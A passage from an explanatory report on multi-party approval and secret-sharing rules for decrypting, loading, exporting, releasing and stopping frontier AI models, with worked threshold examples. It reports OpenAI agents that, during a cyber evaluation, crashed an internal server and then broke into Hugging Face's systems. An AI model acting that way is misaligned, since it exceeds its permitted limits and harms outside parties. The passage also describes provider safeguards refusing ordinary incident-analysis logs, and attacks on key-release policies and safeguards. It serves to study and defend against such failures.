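| Backup | Encrypted, unless someone backed up a plain copy | Only to read an encrypted backup |
| Transfer | Encrypted | No, but the copy is unreadable without the key |
| Loading | Decrypted into a machine's memory | Yes |
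| Use | Unencrypted in memory | No |

The quorum's best opportunity is therefore loading. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave backups outside their design but warn that insecure ones may defeat it.

### Access through an interface

Most people who use a frontier model never receive its weights. They send requests to a server that has already loaded the model, and ordinary permissions determine what they can do. They may need an API key, but it is only a password for software and cannot decrypt anything.

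The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure of such permissions. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. Rule R would not have stopped the contractors, because Anthropic's servers had already loaded the model for legitimate users.

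Permissions can also be too strict. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, wanted to use commercial models to analyse an attack on its systems. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the providers' safeguards rejected the logs because they contained malicious code. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, whose published weights it could use without a provider's permission. A key quorum has no role with either kind of model, because the provider's permissions control the use of a hosted model and published weights need no secret key.

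Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes need more access than ordinary users. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access covers only prompts and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access also lets evaluators see all of the model's internal calculations and train the model further (fine-tuning).

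In the Google-supported paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) define white-box access more broadly, to include full access to the weights. The difference matters because a developer can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through an interface without handing over the weights, as Charnock and colleagues note.

| Evaluator's access | What controls it | Does the evaluator need the key? |
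|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Interface permissions | No |
| Grey-box | Interface permissions | No |
| White-box through an interface | Interface permissions | No |
| White-box with a copy of encrypted weights | Key release | Yes |

Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with interface access may still be able to infer secret details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and a key quorum cannot prevent this.

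A quorum can, however, decide whether a special version of the model becomes available, such as the "helpful-only" version that evaluators sometimes test, which does not refuse harmful requests. The company could encrypt this version with a separate file key and require approval under Rule R each time a server loads it. The quorum would need to act quickly. Charnock and colleagues report that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A three-day wait for signatures would have used up much of that time.

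### Releasing the key to a machine

People cannot approve every load of a model that serves the public. If 2,000 servers each loaded the weights once a day, a request would arrive every 43 seconds on average. If three approvers each spent a minute on every request, they would need 100 hours a day between them.

People can approve the software once, and a key management system (KMS) can release the key to any machine that proves it is running that software. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, whose memory other programs on the machine cannot read. As proof, the hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement containing hashes of the software it has started.

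In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the KMS holds the key-encryption key and a policy listing the approved software. Key release then works as follows:

1. A server starts a small program, the loader, in its trusted environment. It gives the loader the encrypted weights and the encrypted file key.
2. The loader creates a temporary key pair, and the hardware includes the public key in its attestation.
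3. The loader opens a secure connection to the KMS and sends it the attestation and the encrypted file key.
4. The KMS checks the hardware's signature and compares the software's hashes with its policy. If they match, it decrypts the file key, encrypts it again under the temporary public key and returns it.
5. The loader uses its temporary private key to recover the file key, then decrypts the weights inside the trusted environment.

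The rest of the server relays these messages but cannot read the file key. It also cannot substitute its own public key for the loader's, because the hardware has signed the loader's key.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a similar system under development. Most of the software that runs the model stays outside the trusted environment, so engineers can change it often without getting the loader approved again. The loader accepts programs for the chips that run the model only if a secure build server has signed them, which is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the code. The company's executives could approve the loader under Rule R, but they would still depend on the build server and the code reviewers for the programs that handle the weights.

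Anthropic called this early research. Methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established, so the company planned to rely on its computing providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines.

The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, another AI developer, explains that protecting the main processor alone is not enough, because the weights also pass through the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. Cohere has a product that protects both. Cohere's *Security Model* lists what its customers must trust, including the processor hardware, the GPU's security firmware and Intel's attestation service. A serious flaw in one of these could expose the weights without any holder's approval.

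### Approving the software and the policy

People who approve a hash cannot tell by reading it what code it identifies. S1, E1 and E2 could all sign the hash of a malicious loader if they relied on the same compromised computer, much as Bybit's staff relied on the same altered website.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. Each approver's team can then build the loader on a separate computer and compare the hashes before signing. The teams also need to review the source code, because a reproducible build will include any mistakes in it.

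The company also needs to withdraw outdated approvals. If it replaces a faulty loader but leaves the old hash in the policy, an attacker can start the old version, pass the attestation check and exploit the fault. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The company should be able to withdraw a hash faster than it can approve a new one.

The policy is an even easier target, because anyone who can edit it can give themselves access to the key. In one of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's examples, an attacker takes over a developer's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights and adds a rule that lets the attacker decrypt them. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its protections do not stop. Rule R therefore also has to cover changes to the policy, as with an HSM's "modify" rule,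 and no administrator account should be able to bypass Rule R.

Moving the KMS to the developer's own machine removes the risk from the cloud account, but the developer must then protect the keys and check attestations correctly. A third option is to run the KMS inside the trusted environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the US research institute RAND effectively requires this at the two highest of its five security levels for model weights, which are meant to resist state-sponsored attackers.

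In that design, the key never leaves the trusted environment, so no one holds a share of it. The quorum can control only the software and its policy. Recovery is also harder, because some trusted environments have no permanent storage. One workaround is to keep the key in the memory of an environment that never shuts down, but an outage could then destroy the key. Backup shares would prevent that loss, but they would take the key outside the environment in another form.

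### Rule R across several keyservers

Anthropic is also exploring arrangements in which other organisations check the trusted code and run their own keyservers. It does not say that these servers would hold shares of one key, but secret sharing would suit this arrangement.

The company could give each of its five holders a keyserver with its own policy and one share. When a loader needs the key, the servers of S1, E1 and E2 check its attestation, then encrypt their shares under its temporary public key. The loader decrypts the shares and combines them to get the key. An attacker who edits one server's policy gets only one share.

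The holders approved the loader in advance, so none of them has to be awake. If each server works 99.9 per cent of the time and the servers fail independently, Rule R is unavailable for about two minutes a year, compared with almost nine hours for a single server. However, the loader receives the key-encryption key, which may unlock other files. With joint decryption, it would receive only the file key it needs.

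For a particularly dangerous model, people may still want to approve every load. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This could work for a model that researchers test a few times a month, but not for one with millions of users.

### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. Employees would have to ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic said it was already introducing such controls.

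Anthropic had reported by May 2025 that it had automated this process for access to model weights. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. The physical key proves who the employee is, and nothing in the description suggests that it contains a share of a decryption key. Anthropic also does not specify who can give the second approval, so the rule may be closer to "any two authorised employees" than to Rule R.

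This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the weights through one stolen account. But the 2025 security standard did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, which included anyone who could request temporary access to systems that process the weights, so it did not promise protection against two such employees working together. Anthropic also said it was still reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

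Anthropic reported several security certifications that required audits, and said outside auditors had suggested improvements to the design of its new controls. These signs are useful but self-reported, and a general certification does not show that an outsider tried and failed to reach the weights with only one approval. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a more specific check by the security firm NCC Group, which examined AWS's claim that its staff cannot access customers' data on its Nitro servers. That check covers AWS's staff, not a model developer's employees.

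Later documents add plans and some opportunities for outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, reports a prototype of its main systems under extreme security practices. Anthropic plans to run models in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. The public roadmap omits some details of current protections to avoid helping attackers.

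Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for managing severe risks. Since April 2026, the policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The first report under version 3 of the policy includes a section on notable security controls, so such a review could examine two-party approval.

These published sources describe approval by people, enforced by software. None of them shows that Anthropic splits a key into shares, but they do not rule out secret sharing in systems Anthropic keeps confidential. They also aren't evidence of what OpenAI or Google does.

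### After decryption

After a server decrypts the weights, the quorum can refuse to approve the next load but cannot take back the copy in memory. Any further control has to come from the machine or the network around it. For instance, a trusted environment can stop an administrator from reading the weights, but NVIDIA warns that its own protections do not cover physical attacks or faulty software inside that environment.

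Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that store its model weights. Because the files are so large, the limit gives the developer time to notice a theft. At ten megabytes per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take almost 28 hours. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary in 2025.

Limiting how much data can leave a system does little to protect the key, which is only 32 bytes long. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from a less protected system needs only the key to decrypt them, so the company should also limit data leaving its backup storage.

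Anthropic has suggested that future loaders might require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that checks for harmful use, before running the model. A similar mechanism could extend Rule R beyond decryption by having the loader require a new signature from the quorum every week and erase the weights if none arrives. The loader would need a clock that the server's administrator could not turn back. The holders would also have to sign several days early, because on the earlier figures a quorum under Rule R is unavailable on about 14 days a year.

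## Does "one security officer plus two executives" fit decisions on frontier model access?

The company's board is considering Rule R (at least one officer and at least two executives) for five decisions about its models. The rule suits the first decision in the table well and the last one badly.

| Decision | Who should consent | Monotone? | What a key can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting model weights | An officer and two executives | Yes | Release of the decryption key to the recipient |
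| Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities | A safety officer, two executives and a member of a board safety committee | Yes if the committee must approve, no if it can only object | Loading the model, but not most of the terms of release |
| Giving an outside evaluator deeper access | The board, once, by contract | Yes | Only access to an encrypted copy of the weights |
| Resuming a paused training run | A safety officer and two executives, one stage at a time | Yes | Access to the saved state of the run, if it is encrypted |
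| Stopping a model in an emergency | Any one or two people on duty | Yes | Nothing, once the model is running |

### Export and release

Exporting weights means sending another organisation or site a copy that it can use. The security officer can judge whether the recipient will protect the weights, and the executives can judge whether the deal is worth the risk. If the company keeps the key in an HSM, approved loaders can decrypt the file key for everyday use, but the HSM requires approval under Rule R before it wraps the file key for a new recipient. Once the recipient decrypts the weights, the company can rely only on its contract.

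Deciding to release a model also means deciding who can use it and with what safeguards. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to be almost as good at carrying out cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI offered a version to the general public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses, while Anthropic restricted access to its model. When three key holders unlock a model, they approve the use of a file that could be released in either way. They could also sign a document that names the version, the users and the safeguards. The loader can check the version and the safety software, but people have to check the rest.

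Security officers may not be the right people to approve a release. Someone who knows how to guard model weights doesn't necessarily know whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen. The board should replace the security officer in the rule with someone who has studied the safety tests, or require both.

The approval may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses risks that arise while a developer is still training a model or using it internally. Its example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation. The company should therefore require approval when a dangerous model first runs internally, and again before the public can use it.

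### Evaluators and paused runs

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

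Like other evaluators, METR would need the decryption key only for its own copy of the weights. Rule R would let any two executives block an evaluator's access, even though the evaluator is there partly to check the executives' decisions. The board could instead approve access once, for a fixed term, and require approval under Rule R to end it early. An evaluator who asked awkward questions would then keep her access unless a security officer and two executives agreed to remove it. Security staff could still suspend a stolen account for a day.

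A key gives more control over a paused training run. If the company encrypts the latest checkpoint, destroys any unencrypted copies and clears the machines' memory, nobody can continue from that point without the key. Someone could still restart from an earlier checkpoint that the company forgot to encrypt.

But the holders cannot learn from the key whether the company has fixed the problem. The closest public example involves evaluations rather than training. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face later that month. Requiring three approvals to resume would have helped only if one of the approvers had asked whether the patch was enough.

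IT Brief New Zealand describes a more gradual restart, in which OpenAI returned a paused model to limited internal use. The first controls were deliberately conservative, and OpenAI later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI said that going step by step let it find and fix gaps before giving more people access. An approval under Rule R could likewise cover one stage and expire after, say, two weeks.

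### Why stopping needs a looser rule

If a model starts attacking other systems, the company may have only minutes to stop it. Under Rule R, an officer who noticed the attack would have to find two executives first. The following table assumes, as before, that each person is reachable with probability 0.9 and that an attacker has a 0.05 chance of obtaining any one person's cooperation or approval key.

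| Rule for stopping | Chance that too few people are reachable | Chance that an attacker can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule R | 0.038 | 0.0007 |
| Any two of five | 0.0005 | 0.023 |
| Any one of five | 0.00001 | 0.226 |

The looser rules make malicious or mistaken stops more likely. That risk is usually worth accepting, because the company can restart a model but cannot undo an attack. Still, a stop can disrupt many users. When Anthropic disabled two models in June, it said that one of them served hundreds of millions of people. A reasonable compromise is to let any one person stop a model for a few hours and any second person extend the stop. Ending an extended stop would require Rule R.

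Secret sharing adds nothing to shutting down a running model. Each person can have a separate signing key, and the machines can shut the model down when they receive one valid stop order. Withholding the decryption key would not stop a model that is already in memory.

People also have to be willing to use the power they have. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".

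### "Two executives unless the officer objects"

An executive who finds Rule R too slow might propose letting two executives act unless an officer objects. The new rule is not monotone, so no secret-sharing scheme can enforce it.

Suppose the dealer shares 17 among the executives using the line 17 + 4x. E1 receives 21 and E2 receives 25, and together they compute 2 × 21 − 25 = 17. If S1 objects, they can still compute 17 from the same two shares.

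*Extremal Set Theory and LWE Based Access Structure Hiding Verifiable Secret Sharing* (2020) lists secret sharing with a veto capability among the variants of the basic method. A veto works only if the objection enters the calculation and the approvers cannot do the calculation elsewhere. Two executives who already have enough shares can leave the objector out. Voting protocols have a similar limit. *Experimental implementation of secure anonymous protocols on an eight-user quantum network* (2020) describes an anonymous veto in which each participant submits a 0 or a 1, a single 1 is a veto, and the participants must agree beforehand to accept the result.

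The simplest substitute is to require an officer's explicit approval, as Rule R does. The other is a delay enforced by a device that holds the whole key. When two executives sign a request, the device notifies both officers and carries out the request after 24 hours unless either officer sends a signed objection.

The two substitutes have different results when neither officer responds. On the earlier figures, both officers are unreachable on about one day in a hundred. On such a day, the executives have to wait if the rule requires positive consent, but a delay that ends the same day lets their request through without any officer having looked at it. An attacker can also keep the officers from responding by blocking their messages. The device could require a signed receipt from at least one officer before the 24 hours begin, but then the request is held up again when both officers are absent.

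Rule R also gives each officer less power than a veto would, because the executives can ask S2 if S1 refuses. The board could require both officers and two executives, but the chance of reaching a quorum would fall to 0.81 × 0.972 = 0.787, so the company would be without one on about 78 days a year. A device that accepts objections from either officer would avoid most of those lost days, but it would count silence as consent.

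### Officers who work for the executives

Under Rule R, the executives cannot use the key even if they dismiss both officers, because they still lack the officers' share. A written policy offers less protection, since the executives might be able to rewrite it the same day.

But they may not need to dismiss anyone. If E1 sets S1's pay, S1 may approve a request that he would otherwise refuse. A criminal would have to reach three people to coerce a quorum, whereas an executive can pressure both officers with one email. Collusion is also easier when the holders are not independent. If all three own stock that will rise when the model is released, they may have the same interest. The company can reduce the executives' power over the officers by having the officers report to a board committee and requiring that committee's consent to dismiss them or change their pay.

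A board committee can have conflicts of its own. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, and it can halt model releases. The coalition Not For Private Gain reported in September that everyone on the nonprofit's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware required it to have, by late October 2026, a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, but it had not named one at the time of the report. Two recently appointed directors ran businesses that were OpenAI customers. The committee's members were part-time, and there was no public evidence that it had its own staff.

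### Adding someone from outside

The company could add an outside auditor, A1, as a third group. The dealer splits 17 into 5 for the officers, 4 for the executives and 8 for A1. The executives share the 4 using the line 4 + 3x, so their shares are 7, 10 and 13. S1, E1, E2 and A1 can then compute 5 + 2 × 7 − 10 + 8 = 17. Without the 8, the people inside the company can't recover the secret even if they all work together, and A1 alone knows nothing about it.

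The next table assumes that outsiders are as easy to reach and as hard to compromise as employees. With two outsiders, A1 and A2 both hold the 8, and either one is enough.

| Rule | Days a year without a quorum | Chance that an attacker obtains a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Rule R | 14 | 0.0007 |
| Rule R and the only outsider | 49 | 0.00004 |
| Rule R and either of two outsiders | 17 | 0.00007 |

Adding a second outsider removes most of the delay, but the company can then ask whichever of the two is more likely to agree. To prevent this, both could come from one organisation that decides internally, but anyone trying to influence the decision would then need to pressure only that organisation.

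An auditor does not report to the executives, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. A board member can demand answers from executives and may have a legal duty to oversee them, but also has duties to the company and may know less about the model. A board member with independent technical staff is probably the better third holder for a release, while an auditor who has inspected the recipient's security may be more useful for an export.

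Outsiders also need to see what they are approving, which creates a risk of leaks. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Under the terms described by CNA, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

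OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish unfavourable findings, but if its evidence comes from conversations with employees, it must either confirm the finding independently or get OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can say so.

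These are rights to investigate and publish, not to approve a release. Giving evaluators a share too could make them less independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator whose approval the company needs every week becomes part of its operations, and may later have to assess a release they approved. They could also be sued if the model caused harm, and worry about liability might lead them to refuse everything or demand legal protection that removes their reason to be careful.

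A company could also capture an outside key holder more directly, by buying it. Mowshowitz relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. After such a purchase, the rule would still require the same approvals, but the key holder would no longer be an outsider. The rule should therefore specify when an outsider loses their place, and the company should replace the key when that happens.

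On balance, a third group makes sense for rare decisions, such as a first release or a restart after a serious incident, but is a poor choice for everyday loading. If the outsider's main job is to expose bad decisions, the right to publish promptly may be more useful than a share of the key.

### When a government changes who can approve

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time and had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

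Holders could lose their eligibility just as suddenly. Lawyers might disagree about whether a share of a decryption key counts as access to a model, but the company would have to act before the lawyers settled it. If an order disqualified two of the five holders, the remaining three could still form a quorum for six of the ten possible pairs under Rule R, nine under Rule H and all ten under a plain 3-of-5 rule.

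In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A developer should make the same check for its holders and their deputies. If some holders are disqualified but a quorum remains, the quorum should create a new key, because the disqualified holders' old shares still work. Earlier research tried to prepare for removals by having a dealer share several secrets in advance and broadcast a message when a holder leaves. Li and Poovendran found that, under the original definition of such schemes, a group of holders could recover all the secrets without waiting for the broadcast. With an HSM there are no old shares, but enough eligible people must remain to change the policy.

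Governments may also want a say in who gets access. A month after the directive, CNBC cited two unnamed sources in reporting that the lists of partners allowed to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable cyber models would need explicit government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays this report and a denial from a White House official, who said the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. By then, after weeks of negotiations, the government had let Anthropic restore access to the two models.

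If the sources are right, the government is in effect another group whose consent the company needs. A rule requiring that consent is monotone, so a dealer could give the government a share. If the government can only object, as it did in June three days after Fable 5's launch, the rule is not monotone and depends on law and procedure.

A share would be a dangerous way to give a government this power, because its holder can block a release by doing nothing and need not explain why. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* criticises the US system for early government access because it uses a classified threshold. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which sets out when regulators can request information and evaluate models. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the June directive, but it supports giving government the power to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statutory process.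 A court can review a decision made under such a process, but it may have little to review when an official fails to approve a request.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, relies on the companies to check themselves. It is one page long and entirely voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies have no common auditor or testing method.

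The last three layers could serve as the groups in a compartmented rule. As described, though, they review the company's controls and make sure it fixes problems. They don't have to approve a release in advance, so a company could follow the accord without giving any of them a share or a vote.

The accord has become more specific since October. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. A company that wants a third group of holders could soon have candidates, but it would have to give them the power to refuse.

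### Do second approvers refuse anything?

A rule that requires several approvals does little if people approve everything. Direct evidence on how well human two-person rules work is scarce, and AI developers do not routinely publish how many requests their second approvers reject. Simmons, who took the two-man rule for nuclear weapons as his model, described the requirement but did not measure how often the second person prevented a mistake.

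OpenAI's safety committee provides a little evidence. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. This shows that an approval body at a frontier developer can slow a release, but Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee did so. It is also hard to judge how strict the committee is without knowing how many releases it reviewed. A committee that discusses a release for weeks may also behave very differently from an executive who gets an approval request on her phone.

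The Bybit theft showed that several people can approve the same false request. Adding evaluators does not automatically solve this. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would miss problems in areas they had no time to examine. He still prefers their access to none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, also quoted there, is more enthusiastic and hopes such access becomes standard.

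The company can make routine approval less likely by sending its holders only a few important requests and having each group record what it checked. To measure the problem, a tester could occasionally submit a harmless request that the holders ought to refuse, such as an export to a recipient who has failed a security review, and count how many approve it. Like a recovery rehearsal, the test should use a dummy key. An outside auditor could publish the results, along with how many real requests the holders approved, refused and sent back for more information.

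The company should also be careful what it tells outsiders. It can reasonably claim that nobody can decrypt a stored model without an officer and two executives, and an auditor can test that claim. The test would not show that the officers are free to refuse, that the model is safe to release or that anyone can stop it once it is running.
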